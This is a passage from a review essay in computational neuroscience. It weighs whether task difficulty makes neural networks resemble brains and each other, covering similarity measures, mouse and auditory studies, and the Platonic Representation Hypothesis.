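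Researchers also dispute how general the relationship is. In a preprint, Conwell and colleagues found no link between effective dimensionality and brain prediction across a diverse set of trained networks. Elmoznino and Bonner answer that effective dimensionality is not comparable across architectures, because some rescale their activity in ways that change the measure. They also averaged each layer's features over image positions before calculating it, whereas Conwell's group included positions. Their defence is reasonable, but it means that effective dimensionality cannot explain why one architecture predicts the brain better than another.

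Dimensionality and the task may be parts of the same explanation. A demanding task could make a network represent more features, and the additional features could improve the match. Dimensionality was higher in trained networks than in untrained ones, and higher after training on varied photographs than on indoor scenes alone. When Elmoznino and Bonner froze the networks and used them to sort images into 50 unfamiliar categories, those with higher dimensionality were more accurate. Since Elmoznino and Bonner did not manipulate dimensionality directly, their data cannot distinguish this explanation from the lottery described above.

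### Changing the task and keeping the data

Tuckute and colleagues provide better evidence that the task itself matters. They trained two architectures on recordings of speech mixed with background sounds. Each recording had labels for a word, the speaker and the background sound, so the same recordings could be used for three tasks. They compared the networks with fMRI responses to 165 natural sounds in two groups, of 8 and 20 people.

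Networks trained to recognise words or speakers generally best predicted the part of the brain response selective for speech. Those trained to identify the background sounds, which included many kinds of music, best predicted the parts selective for music and pitch. The sounds were identical, so only the task can explain these differences.

A third kind of network had to give all three labels at once, and the deeper architecture trained this way predicted auditory cortex best overall. This is perhaps the most direct support for the principle from brain data, because three tasks together are harder than one and the architecture and sounds did not change. But people also recognise words, speakers and background sounds, so the network may have improved because its tasks covered more of what auditory cortex does. An equally difficult set of tasks that people never perform might not have helped.

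They also retrained the networks on the same speech without the background sounds. These networks predicted brain responses less well in every comparison, across both tasks, both architectures and both groups of people. Recognising speech in noise is harder than recognising it in quiet in nearly the strict sense, since a network that can do the first can usually do the second. But removing the noise also removed most of the variety from the training data. The clean speech included no background music, which may be one reason why the networks trained on it were worse at predicting responses to music.

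Tuckute and colleagues also tested nine networks that other groups had built for purposes such as transcribing speech or separating voices. Only about half of them matched the brain better than the hand-built model did, so good performance on an auditory task was not enough to produce a better match. The networks differed in too many ways to say why the others did not.

The Taskonomy networks allow a similar comparison in vision. Höfling and colleagues describe 26 networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture, trained on the same 4 million pictures of indoor scenes, each for a different task. Mahner and colleagues' comparison of 23 networks that differed only in their task shows that this design can be informative. But most of the tasks are not nested, so a difference between two networks shows an effect of the kind of task, not of its difficulty. Indoor scenes are also a narrow range of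 images. If that limits how brain-like any of the networks can become, comparing them will understate the effect of the task.

### The mouse

Mice are a useful test because they see very differently from primates. Santiago Cadena and colleagues reported in 2019 that untrained networks predicted activity in mouse visual cortex about as well as networks trained to recognise objects in ImageNet. If training on ImageNet made networks resemble brains in general, it should have improved the predictions for mice too.

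In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023) looked for a task and an architecture that suited the mouse better. They compared many networks with recordings from six visual areas of mice viewing 118 natural images. The following results are a selection. The score measures how well a network predicts the neurons' responses, corrected for noise. For networks trained without labels, ImageNet accuracy comes from a readout added afterwards.

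| Network | Training | Image width in pixels | ImageNet accuracy | Score for mouse neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | With labels | 224 | 71.6% | 26.0% |
| VGG16 | With labels | 64 | 58.3% | 33.2% |
| Four layers, six parallel streams | None | 64 | 11.1% | 33.7% |
| Four layers, six parallel streams | With labels | 64 | 34.2% | 36.6% |
| ResNet-152 | With labels | 64 | 65.2% | 37.7% |
| AlexNet | With labels | 64 | 36.2% | 37.3% |
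| AlexNet | Contrastive | 64 | 16.1% | 41.3% |

The network at the top is the most accurate on ImageNet and has the lowest score. Earlier studies of the mouse had borrowed it from research on primates. A small untrained network scores well above it. Training helps when the images are small, but training with labels raises the four-layer network's score by only about 3 points. Across all the networks, ImageNet accuracy was uncorrelated with the score, whereas in primates the two rise together over the full range of networks.

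Very deep networks had no advantage over shallow ones, which is consistent with the mouse's visual cortex having fewer successive stages than a primate's. The best network, AlexNet with contrastive training, reached about 90% of the consistency between one mouse and another.

Nayebi and colleagues also used networks to control a simulated rodent that had to collect rewards in a maze. A visual system trained on ImageNet without labels earned an average of 297, compared with 262 for one trained with labels. Training the visual system directly on the maze's rewards earned the most, 462, compared with 412 for contrastive training on images of the maze. Yet the contrastive version matched mouse neurons better and was also better at unfamiliar tasks, such as judging an object's size and position. Nayebi and colleagues infer that the mouse has a general-purpose visual system.

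These results do not contradict contravariance, because mice may not be among the systems that can solve ImageNet. They choose correctly between two objects about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and nobody has shown that they could learn hundreds of categories. If they cannot, improving networks at ImageNet need not make them more like mice.

Researchers should therefore choose a task that suits the species, preferably before they look at the neural scores. Nayebi and colleagues had an independent reason for using small images. A mouse can resolve at most half a cycle of a striped pattern per degree of its visual field, and showing one cycle takes two pixels, so an image needs about one pixel per degree. Mouse V1 covers roughly 60 to 90 degrees, which makes 64 pixels a sensible width. Reducing VGG16's images from 224 pixels to 64 raised its score by 7 points. They had no comparable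 reason to expect contrastive training to do best, and they say they would not have predicted it from existing experiments on mice. The image-size result is therefore better evidence for matching the task to the animal.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

To isolate the effect of difficulty, researchers need strictly nested tasks that use the same images. They could train one group of networks to sort photographs into 1,000 fine categories, another to sort them into 100 broader categories made by merging those, and a third to sort them into 10 made by merging again. A network that gives the right fine label for 75% of the photographs also gives the right broad label for at least 75% once its labels are merged. If all three tasks require the same accuracy, every solution to the fine task is therefore also a solution to the broader ones.

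Each group should include many networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. The researchers would measure how well each network predicts responses in visual cortex, each network's effective dimensionality, and how much the networks within a group differ. They would then repeat the experiment with a second set of images and a second architecture. Longer training can improve the match by itself, so some networks should train on the easy task for as long as others train on the hard one.

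If difficulty is the main cause, training on finer categories should make networks more like the brain and more like each other, whichever images and architecture they use. If the images matter most, changing them should affect the match much more than changing the number of categories. If dimensionality matters most, networks with equal dimensionality should match the brain equally well even when their tasks differ in difficulty.

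Another group of networks could learn to sort the photographs into the 1,000 categories and also to report something no primate can see, such as a code hidden in tiny changes to the pixels. This task is harder still, but primates cannot do it. If these networks became more like each other without becoming more like the brain, difficulty would explain why networks become similar, but whether they also resemble the brain would depend on the choice of task.

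Some of this work is already under way. An abstract in the Vision Sciences Society's *Object Recognition* session describes a platform that trains one standard architecture on many combinations of rendered images and objectives to find which make networks more like biological vision. The same platform could train networks on nested tasks.

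## What similarity scores can and cannot show

An experiment with nested tasks would show little if researchers scored the results with a measure that does not distinguish deep from shallow resemblance. Two networks can get equal scores because they resemble the brain equally well, or because the measure does not capture the differences between them.

### How a flexible fit evens out the scores

When a layer has thousands of units, the regression used to measure linear predictivity can often approximate a neuron's responses reasonably well by combining features that only loosely resemble them. Two very different networks can both have enough features to do this.

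In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) tested similarity measures by comparing 19 vision models with one another instead of with brains. The models included versions of four architectures with random, untrained weights. A good measure should give higher scores to two trained networks than to a trained and an untrained one. To see how clearly each measure separated these two kinds of pair, they divided the difference between the average scores by the scores' typical spread. Over 17 sets of images, the result averaged 3.70 for Procrustes distance, which allows only rotations, reflections, shifts and a change of overall size, and 0.87 for linear predictivity. Linear predictivity separated the pairs less clearly because trained networks could predict the activity of untrained ones quite well, which kept the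 scores of mismatched pairs high.

This flexibility does no harm when prediction is the only goal. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) makes this point about brain–computer interfaces, which need accurate predictions regardless of the mechanism. In basic research, however, scientists often assume that a network that predicts better is a better model of how the brain works.

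Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, challenge that assumption with a controlled experiment on IT recordings that Brain-Score uses. They argue, among other things, that much of the networks' success at predicting IT neurons comes from the image background. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, reply that IT neurons carry information about more than an object's category, so a prediction that uses the background may reflect something the neurons really do. This answers the objection about backgrounds, but it does not show that the network and the neurons process the background in the same way.

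### Telling one brain area from another

Höfling and colleagues compared 47 models with the brain activity of ten people watching videos. Their results show that linear predictivity separates the leading models poorly. On their scale, a score of 1 means that a model predicts activity in an area of one person's brain as well as the same area of another person's brain does. The best model for each area scored at least 1 in 13 of the 19 areas and at least 0.79 in the rest. The highest score was 1.33, from a version of CLIP that processes each video frame separately.

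These scores make the models look better than they are, because one person's brain scan is a noisy predictor of another's. In V3A, an area outside the ventral stream, the best model scored 1.26 but explained only about 16% of the variance. Höfling and colleagues point out that the average of nine people's scans predicts the tenth person's scan much better than a single scan does, and that this may be a more meaningful target.

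Höfling and colleagues then added a second requirement, based on what they call an alignment pattern. The pattern for V1, for example, is the list of 19 scores that measure how similar one person's V1 activity is to the activity in each of the 19 areas in another person. The match might be very close for V1, nearly as close for V2, and poor for a region that prefers faces. Each area has its own pattern, and the patterns are stable across people. The average correlation between the pattern from one pair of people and the pattern from the others was 0.91 for V1 and ranged from 0.68 to 0.91 across all 19 areas.

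The test for a model replaced the first person's V1 with the model layer that best matched it, and checked whether that layer produced the same pattern. The test mainly used RSA, because RSA scores had not reached the person-to-person level. The next table gives the results for four areas. In the first two columns of scores, 1 means as good as another person's brain.

| Area | Best model, linear predictivity | Best model, RSA | Correlation of alignment patterns between people |
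|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.10 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| V4 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| V3A | 1.26 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| V6 | 1.21 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

No model reproduced people's alignment patterns as well as other people's brains did. Models with tied scores for an area often had quite different patterns, and the highest-scoring models often did not have the most brain-like patterns. The V-JEPA 2 models, which led the overall ranking, reproduced the patterns poorly in most areas. When Höfling and colleagues kept only the models that were tied for best on both score and pattern, few remained for most areas.

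Measured by linear predictivity, V-JEPA 2 layers matched V1 and higher areas about equally well. A good model of V1 should match higher areas less well, because features become more complex along the visual hierarchy, and a weighted sum of V1 activity should not be able to reproduce the more complex ones. A layer that predicts every area well may be an excellent tool for forecasting brain activity, but it is a doubtful model of any one area.

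The alignment patterns are also only correlations, based on ten people's brain scans averaged over three-second clips. Höfling and colleagues chose each model's layer by its score for the brain area, so another layer might have had a better pattern. Even so, the result makes a high score weaker evidence of a shared solution.

Höfling and colleagues connect this to the contravariance principle. There are many more ways to match a brain poorly than closely, so a middling score is weak evidence of which solution a network has found. They suggest that networks and brains may share a general-purpose description of natural scenes, which would raise any competent network's score, but differ in the computations that matter most for the task. This fits Chen and Bonner's view that common features come from natural images in general. It would also explain why scores rise with accuracy at first and then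 level off.

### Why different measures give different rankings

The same models get different scores from different similarity measures. According to Yamins and Nayebi, Ansh Soni and colleagues found in 2024 that scores from linear predictivity and RSA correlated at 0.73 across a large set of models, compared with 0.67 for linear predictivity and CKA, and 0.64 for RSA and CKA. Squaring these correlations gives 53%, 45% and 41%, so any two measures share only about half of their variance. The network that scores as most brain-like on one measure could easily rank below another network on a different measure.

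One way to choose a similarity measure is to test how closely it tracks networks' behaviour. Bo and colleagues trained a linear readout on a late layer of each of 19 models to sort images into 16 categories. The images included silhouettes, sketches, photographs with added noise, and pictures in which an object had the shape of one category and the texture of another. They compared every pair of models by the readouts' answers and errors, and also by eight measures of representational similarity. They then calculated how closely the scores from each measure agreed with the behavioural scores.

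The average correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes distance, 0.64 for CKA and 0.52 for RSA. It was only 0.26 for linear predictivity, the measure neuroscientists use most. Bo and colleagues conclude that researchers who care about function should prefer measures of overall geometry.

Comparing networks by their behaviour clearly separated trained from untrained networks, but barely separated convolutional networks from transformers. A measure that matches units individually separated those two architectures much better. The two architectures therefore produced similar answers even though their units were detectably different, as one would expect if the task constrains a network's outputs more tightly than its internal arrangement.

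### Duplicated units and the reply from contravariance theory

Yamins and Nayebi draw the opposite conclusion about the measures. They reply to Theiss and colleagues that duplicated units and other features irrelevant to the task can distort RSA scores. The same is true of CKA. Suppose one unit's activity is 2 for a truck and 0 for a cat or a dog, and a second unit's is 1 for the dog and 0 for the other two. The cat is then 1 away from the dog and 2 away from the truck. If the network has nine copies of the second unit, the cat is 3 away from the dog and still 2 away from the truck. The copies change the order of the distances without adding any information, and they hardly change linear predictivity.

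Experimenters can produce the same effect by accident. If they record from a patch of cortex where most neurons have similar tuning, those neurons will dominate the distances just as duplicated units do. So when linear predictivity and RSA give different results for a network, the cause may be the network or the choice of recording sites. Yamins and Nayebi say these possibilities are very different and leave open which is correct.

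Yamins and Nayebi's theory implies that, among networks that perform a hard task well, linear predictivity should track behaviour better than RSA and CKA do. Bo and colleagues found the reverse in a set of 19 models. Yamins and Nayebi reply that the theory does not apply to many of those models, which had random filters and performed poorly. If they are right, RSA and CKA looked better mainly because they distinguish untrained networks from trained ones well.

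"Many" may be an exaggeration if each of the four architectures contributed one untrained version. But those four networks would still have a large influence, because they would appear in 66 of the 171 possible pairs. The reply is therefore plausible, though Yamins and Nayebi have not tested it.

Repeating the analysis with only networks that do the task well would test this. If linear predictivity then tracked behaviour best, Yamins and Nayebi would have a good case. If RSA and CKA still did better, the features they respond to would evidently matter for behaviour. Removing the untrained networks from the existing tables would be an easy start, but the remaining networks may behave too similarly to give reliable correlations, so a larger set would be better. The readout could also affect the outcome, because a readout with limited training learns faster from a feature that many units carry.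 Duplicated units might therefore influence behaviour after all.

### Images that only a network confuses

Two other tests do not use a fitted map. In 2023 Jenelle Feather, Josh McDermott and colleagues published a study of model metamers, which are inputs that a network treats as equivalent to a natural input. To make one, the researchers start with noise and adjust it in small steps until it produces almost the same activity in a chosen layer as, say, a photograph of a dog. If the network discards the same information as the human visual system, people should also see a dog.

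People often could not recognise metamers from the late layers of many networks. These metamers looked or sounded like noise to them, even though the networks classified them correctly. Regression cannot correct this mismatch, because a photograph and its metamer produce the same activity in the layer, so every weighted sum of that activity is also the same for both. If neurons in the corresponding brain area respond differently to the two, the model's prediction must be wrong for at least one of them, whatever the coefficients. Ordinary benchmarks do not detect this error because they contain no metamers.

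This finding is a problem for the comparison with brains, and partly for convergence among networks. The metamers that people failed to recognise were often unrecognisable to other networks as well, so each network ignored some differences that the task did not require it to ignore. This fits better with the task still having many solutions than with it having very few. Supporters of contravariance can reply, as they can about texture, that including such inputs would make the task harder.

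### Whether networks and people make the same mistakes

The other test uses errors. Two systems can both be right 80% of the time but fail on different images, and if they work differently one would expect them to. Error consistency, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues applied to networks and people in 2020, measures how often two systems are right or wrong on the same images, after allowing for chance:

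*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of images on which the two systems are both right or both wrong, and *p*ₑ is the share expected from their accuracies alone. If both are right 80% of the time, they should agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the images. If they agree on 84%, *κ* is 0.16 divided by 0.32, or 0.5. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

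Geirhos and colleagues found that networks with different architectures made very similar errors, but the agreement between networks and people was only a little above chance. The contravariance principle predicts the similarity among networks if recognising objects has few solutions, but the solution they share does not appear to be the human one. The networks were also trained on similar images with similar methods, and either of these could make their errors alike regardless of how hard the task is.

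A difference in errors is stronger evidence than a similarity would be. In the experiments in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, networks with nearly identical representations almost always performed alike, but networks that performed alike often had dissimilar representations. Matching errors would therefore not prove that a network and a person represent images the same way, whereas different errors show that something differs. The difference need not be in visual cortex. Feather and colleagues point out that behaviour depends on both a representation and whatever reads it out, so a mismatch could come from either.

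Newer models have narrowed the gap on some tests but not closed it. Feather and colleagues describe networks behaving increasingly like people on some where networks used to do badly. But *LAION-C* (2025), which tested several families of vision models on distorted images, reports values of *κ* between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* also notes that agreement on individual images has stayed low even though larger models do better on unfamiliar kinds of image.

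The size of the remaining gap is uncertain because people do not always agree with one another either. The *LAION-C* data include only one human response per image, so they cannot be used to calculate how consistent two people would be. A moderate *κ* between a model and people is also easy to get. Suppose two systems are always right about half of the images, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right about each of the rest. Both are 80% accurate and they agree on 76% of the images, which gives a *κ* of 0.25. All they share is that the same images are hard for both, perhaps because those images are the most distorted.

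Studies of models that combine vision and language more often measure how well people agree with each other. In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025), every model's error pattern on six chart-reading tests matched people's much less closely than two groups of people matched each other. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) compares which objects matter most in people's and models' descriptions of a scene. Two groups of five people agreed on the most important object 73% of the time, while nineteen models' agreement with people ranged from 57% to 65%.

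A model that becomes more accurate may still make mistakes that few people would make. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found that recent models have eliminated most of the kinds of error it tracked in scene descriptions, and that the remaining mistakes are mainly about spatial relations.

### As similar as another brain

Because brains differ from one another, it is unreasonable to expect a model to get a perfect similarity score. Feather and colleagues therefore propose the NeuroAI Turing Test, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine's conversation could pass for a person's. To pass, a model's behaviour and internal activity must differ from a brain's no more than one brain's differ from another's.

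Researchers choose a measure and calculate the distance between every pair of animals or people, then between the model and each individual. They should correct both sets of distances for noise. They then test statistically whether the two sets could come from the same distribution. The model passes if they could and if its distances to individuals are not systematically larger than the distances between individuals.

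By this standard, models are closer to the brain in some areas than ordinary noise ceilings suggest. Feather and colleagues estimate that the best models reach about 90% of the animal-to-animal or person-to-person level on common benchmarks for macaque IT cortex and human fMRI. Models of the rodent entorhinal cortex also come close to this level. But models fall far short in part of the monkey frontal cortex, and RSA shows a clear gap for human hearing.

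The result of the test depends on the similarity measure, as Höfling and colleagues' scores show. The entorhinal result should also be treated with caution because Schaeffer's group found few grid cells in such networks. *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* opens with a similar failure, in which the most predictive models lacked key properties of the circuit being modeled. Feather and colleagues accept that each measure is a different test and leave the choice of measure to the researcher.

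Small samples also make the test easier to pass, because a model passes when researchers fail to find a difference. Many monkey studies, including the 2014 study of IT cortex, use only two animals. This gives a single pair to compare with the model, which is far too few to establish a distribution. Noisy recordings can also make it easier for a model to pass if researchers do not fully correct for the noise.

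The behavioural requirement also excludes any network that recognises objects better than people do, because an observer could tell it from a person by its answers.

### Choosing the map from comparisons between animals

Thobani and colleagues propose using comparisons between animals to decide how flexible the map between a network and a brain should be. They would find the strictest class of maps that still predicts one animal's activity from another's as accurately as possible, then use the same class for networks. For example, if weighted sums are both necessary and sufficient to match two mice, a network should not have to match a mouse neuron for neuron, but it should not be allowed a more flexible map either.

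Their main criterion is that a good class of maps should make the same area look similar in different animals and different areas look different. Let *a* be the average dissimilarity between an area and the same area in other animals, and *b* its average dissimilarity to other areas. The score is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A stricter map can score lower, although many researchers had assumed it would do better. Suppose weighted sums give *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6, while a strict unit-by-unit match gives *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.9. The score falls from 0.67 to 0.22 because the same area in two animals no longer matches under the strict map.

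Thobani and colleagues found this pattern in copies of an artificial network, in 31 mice and in human fMRI data. Matching individual units was worse than using weighted sums, both for predicting the same area and for distinguishing different ones. For the artificial networks and the mice, the most accurate maps also accounted for the activation function, as in the zippering experiments. For human fMRI, ordinary weighted sums did best, perhaps because each measurement averages over so many neurons that the activation function's effect can't be detected.

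Any two animals' brain responses should be predictable from each other, so Thobani and colleagues also require the comparison between network and brain to work in both directions. Predicting the network from the brain reveals features that only the network has, which can't be detected by the usual method of predicting the brain from the network.

The direction of prediction made a large difference for a family of models trained with a spatial constraint that makes nearby units tend to respond alike, as nearby neurons do in cortex. The constraint hardly affected the scores when researchers predicted human fMRI responses from the models, but when Thobani and colleagues predicted the models from the fMRI responses, models with a moderate constraint clearly did better than models without one. Supporters of contravariance can count the constraint as one more demand that narrows the set of solutions,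 but it concerns how a network arranges its units, and recognising objects does not require it.

The reverse direction is also more vulnerable to incomplete data. Electrodes sample a tiny fraction of the neurons in an area, and if they miss the ones that carry a feature, that feature will seem to exist only in the network. Thobani and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to study how much it distorts the scores.

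## What the principle lends to the claim that AI models converge

Cao and Yamins proposed the contravariance principle to explain why neural networks resemble brains. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Huh and colleagues, uses it to support a much larger claim, that AI models are converging on one statistical model of reality even when they differ in training data, purpose and type of input. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the models are supposedly learning to represent the reality that produces them.

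### From hard tasks to many tasks

Huh and colleagues argue that every training example and every objective adds a constraint on a model, so as the number of tasks grows, fewer representations can be competent at all of them. They call this the multitask scaling hypothesis and credit the idea to Cao and Yamins. They define tasks broadly enough that a language model with one training objective is in effect learning many, since predicting the next word of any text on the internet takes some grammar, geography and arithmetic.

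A larger number of tasks can be easier to solve than a smaller number. Three easy tasks, such as telling squares from circles, red from green and light from dark, probably have far more solutions than ImageNet alone. The hypothesis follows from Cao and Yamins's definition only if the larger set of tasks includes the smaller one. That is a reasonable approximation for models that are trained on ever larger shares of the same internet.

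The hypothesis also has the same gap as the original argument, because a task with fewer solutions does not necessarily have more similar ones. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), which is about the control of movement, raises the same objection to contravariance.

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, fill part of this gap by proving what a system must represent if it performs enough tasks well. In their setup, a few hidden variables describe each situation, and the system receives a series of noisy observations of them. Each task is a yes-or-no question about whether some weighted sum of the variables exceeds a threshold. If the variables are the ripeness and size of a fruit, one task might be to decide whether ripeness is above 0.3, and another whether size is above 0.2. The paper proves that a system that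 gives the correct probability of a "yes" in every task must encode its best estimate of every variable, provided there are at least as many tasks as variables and the tasks together depend on all the variables in sufficiently different ways.

The proof works because a correct probability can be converted into a distance from the threshold. Suppose the noise in one observation of ripeness has a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging four observations halves this to 0.1. If the average is 0.4, it lies one standard deviation above the threshold of 0.3, and the correct probability of a "yes" is about 84%. Anyone who knows the noise can work back from 84% to 0.4, and can work out the size from a second probability in the same way. Without noise, the answer would be a certain "yes" for a ripeness of either 0.31 or 0.4, so the system could discard the difference.

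In experiments with two variables, Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks on such tasks, then fitted a linear readout using three of the four quadrants of possible situations. In the fourth quadrant, the readout explained about 96% of the variance in the hidden variables. With more variables, readouts did badly when there were fewer tasks than variables and improved once there were at least as many. Small transformers did almost perfectly when the number of tasks equaled or exceeded the number of variables.

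This result shows how adding tasks could make the remaining solutions more alike, as well as fewer, by ruling out those that discard a variable. It also applies to networks with different tasks. If one network answers questions about ripeness and size, and another answers questions about their sum and their difference, both must encode the same two variables. But the theorem covers only variables that the tasks depend on, and it does not restrict what else each network represents. If no question depends on colour, a network need not represent it. Huh and colleagues accept a similar limit, noting that a system that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common.

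### Larger networks and simpler solutions

Contravariance is only one of three reasons that Huh and colleagues give for convergence. The second, which they call the capacity hypothesis, is that larger models are more likely to find the best representation. Suppose representations lie on a line and the best one is at 5. One small architecture can reach only the points from 0 to 3, and another only those from 7 to 10. If training finds the best point each can reach, they end up at 3 and 7. Larger versions that can both reach 5 will both end up there.

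Cao and Yamins give nearly the opposite advice. They think comparisons with the brain work best when a network is just large enough for its task, because spare capacity allows more solutions. They consider every network that reaches a given level of performance, and enlarging the networks can only add to that set. Huh and colleagues instead consider networks that training has brought close to the best possible performance. Their argument holds only if the best representation is unique and training gets near it.

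The recurrent-network experiment in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* weakly supports Huh and colleagues. Wider networks became more alike when the amount of feature learning was held constant, but the platonic hypothesis concerns how models arrange their inputs, and static representations showed no uniform trend. Size also mattered little among the 162 vision models that Mahner and colleagues compared.

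In practice the conflict may be smaller, because engineers usually expect a larger language model to predict text more accurately. Predicting text more accurately is a harder task in Cao and Yamins's sense and may need the extra capacity, so even a very large model could be just large enough for what it does. To separate the two views, researchers would have to enlarge models while holding their performance fixed.

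Two large models can compute the same function and still represent their inputs differently, as Braun and colleagues showed with their elephants. Huh and colleagues' third reason is meant to solve this problem. They argue that deep networks tend towards simple solutions, and that this tendency grows stronger with size. It comes partly from deliberate penalties, such as those that keep weights small, and partly from training itself. Braun and colleagues' proof that the smallest possible weights fix the geometry of a linear network shows how such a tendency could work.

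But the preference for simple solutions comes from how networks learn, so any convergence it causes is not due to the difficulty of the task. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to find solutions that networks don't usually reach. After training one network on a task, the researchers train a second with a penalty whenever its activity can be linearly predicted from the first network's, and then repeat the process. The later networks still solve the task, but with a different geometry and different dynamics. They tend to hold information in continually changing patterns of activity rather than stable ones. Some of them do better than the usual solution in difficult conditions outside their training. This weakens the suggestion that the solution models usually settle on is also the one that generalises best.

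The principle also applies only within a fixed class of architectures, whereas the platonic hypothesis is supposed to hold across classes. The best-known evidence for the hypothesis hardly tests whether it does, because the vision and language models in the main comparison were all transformers. Vafidis and colleagues' theorem gives more support for convergence across architectures, since it applies to any system that gives the correct probabilities.

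### Photographs and sentences

The largest difference between the two claims is that contravariance compares solutions to the same task, while the platonic hypothesis, as Yamins and Nayebi describe it, compares solutions to different tasks that arise from a common underlying world. They say that contravariance predicts very close alignment, and that alignment across different tasks is surprisingly high but much lower. They consider the platonic hypothesis mostly empirical for now, though they hope someone will soon be able to treat it as rigorously as contravariance.

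Huh and colleagues tested the convergence claim with pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then scored each vision-language pair by how many nearest neighbours the two models shared, as in their comparison of 78 vision models. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with vision models. Vision models trained on images with captions matched language models best, and further training on ImageNet labels reduced the match. That fits the idea that a narrow task permits representations that a broad one would rule out.

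The highest score was 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. With 1,024 pictures, two unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours on average, so the agreement is far above chance. It is still far from complete, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

To explain why different senses should lead to the same representation at all, they need an argument that contravariance does not supply. They imagine a world that consists of separate events, some of which tend to occur close together in time. A contrastive learner in this world has to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. Under mild conditions, the best such learner represents observations *a* and *b* so that

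similarity(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))] + a constant

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability of observing the two close together. Suppose thunder and lightning each make up 10% of observations, and 5% of nearby pairs consist of one followed by the other. If they were unrelated, the figure would be 1%. They go together five times as often as chance would predict, and the logarithm of 5 is about 1.6. If a camera and a writer both record every event, each in their own way, the probabilities are the same for pictures and words, so a vision model and a language model should learn the same similarities.

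In a real example, Huh and colleagues worked out which colours are similar from how often they appear near each other in photographs, and separately from language models trained only on text. Both methods produced roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

The proof requires each observation to correspond to exactly one event, which is rarely true. The caption "a dog on a beach" fits many photographs, and Huh and colleagues note that no photograph expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that if one source carries less information than the other, their representations can align only up to a limit. In a preliminary test, they shortened detailed captions by varying amounts and found that language models matched vision models better with longer captions.

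### What the models agree on

Since 2024 other researchers have asked how much of the measured convergence is real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the width and depth of large models raise similarity scores even between unrelated representations. When a layer has many units and the test has few images, measures such as CKA give scores above zero for pure noise. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models allow more comparisons, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

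To correct for this, they shuffle the captions so that each picture goes with the wrong text, and repeat the comparison many times. This shows what score the two models would get by chance. They take the score that only 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed as the new zero, and leave a perfect match at 1. If that threshold is 0.3, a raw score of 0.4 becomes 0.1 divided by 0.7, or about 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another measure of overall geometry, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For agreement on nearest neighbours, it stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to one another but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis and describe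 it as a refinement of the platonic one. Some trend in overall geometry remains after the correction, but it is clearly much weaker than it first appeared.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that this conclusion mixes up two distinctions. Nearest-neighbour agreement is local, but it also ignores distances and compares only which items are neighbours. CKA is global, but it also depends on the sizes of the similarities. To separate scale from distance, the paper compares minimum spanning trees, each of which connects all 1,024 items with 1,023 links of the shortest possible total length. Two models agree to the extent that their trees contain the same links, whatever the lengths.

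After the same correction for chance, all 204 pairs agreed significantly on both neighbours and tree links, and agreement on both generally rose with model size. You et al. then gave a shared link less credit the more its length differed between the two models. The first column of percentages below is calculated from their formula, and the other two are their results.

| Tolerance setting | Credit for a link whose length differs by 10% | Neighbour agreement remaining | Tree agreement remaining |
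|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | under 0.01% | 6% | 5.5% |

Some decline is inevitable, since the strictest of these settings gives almost no credit to a 10% difference. The advantage of larger models also shrank at both scales as the settings became stricter, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, locally and globally, and much less on the distances between them. They found the same pattern with videos and text.

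Their evidence about distances is stronger than their evidence about global structure. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. This may be one reason tree agreement and neighbour agreement correlated at 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an explanation for why models agree more on which objects are neighbours than on the exact distances between them. They propose that a model represents each object as a weighted sum of a few attributes, such as "animal" or "has wheels". Good models agree on which attributes an object has, because that is a fact about the object, but the weight of each attribute depends on the model's architecture and training. A cat and a dog share many attributes, so they will be neighbours in any good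 model, but the exact distance between them will vary. In keeping with this, representations of common words, which models have seen more often, match better across models than those of rare words.

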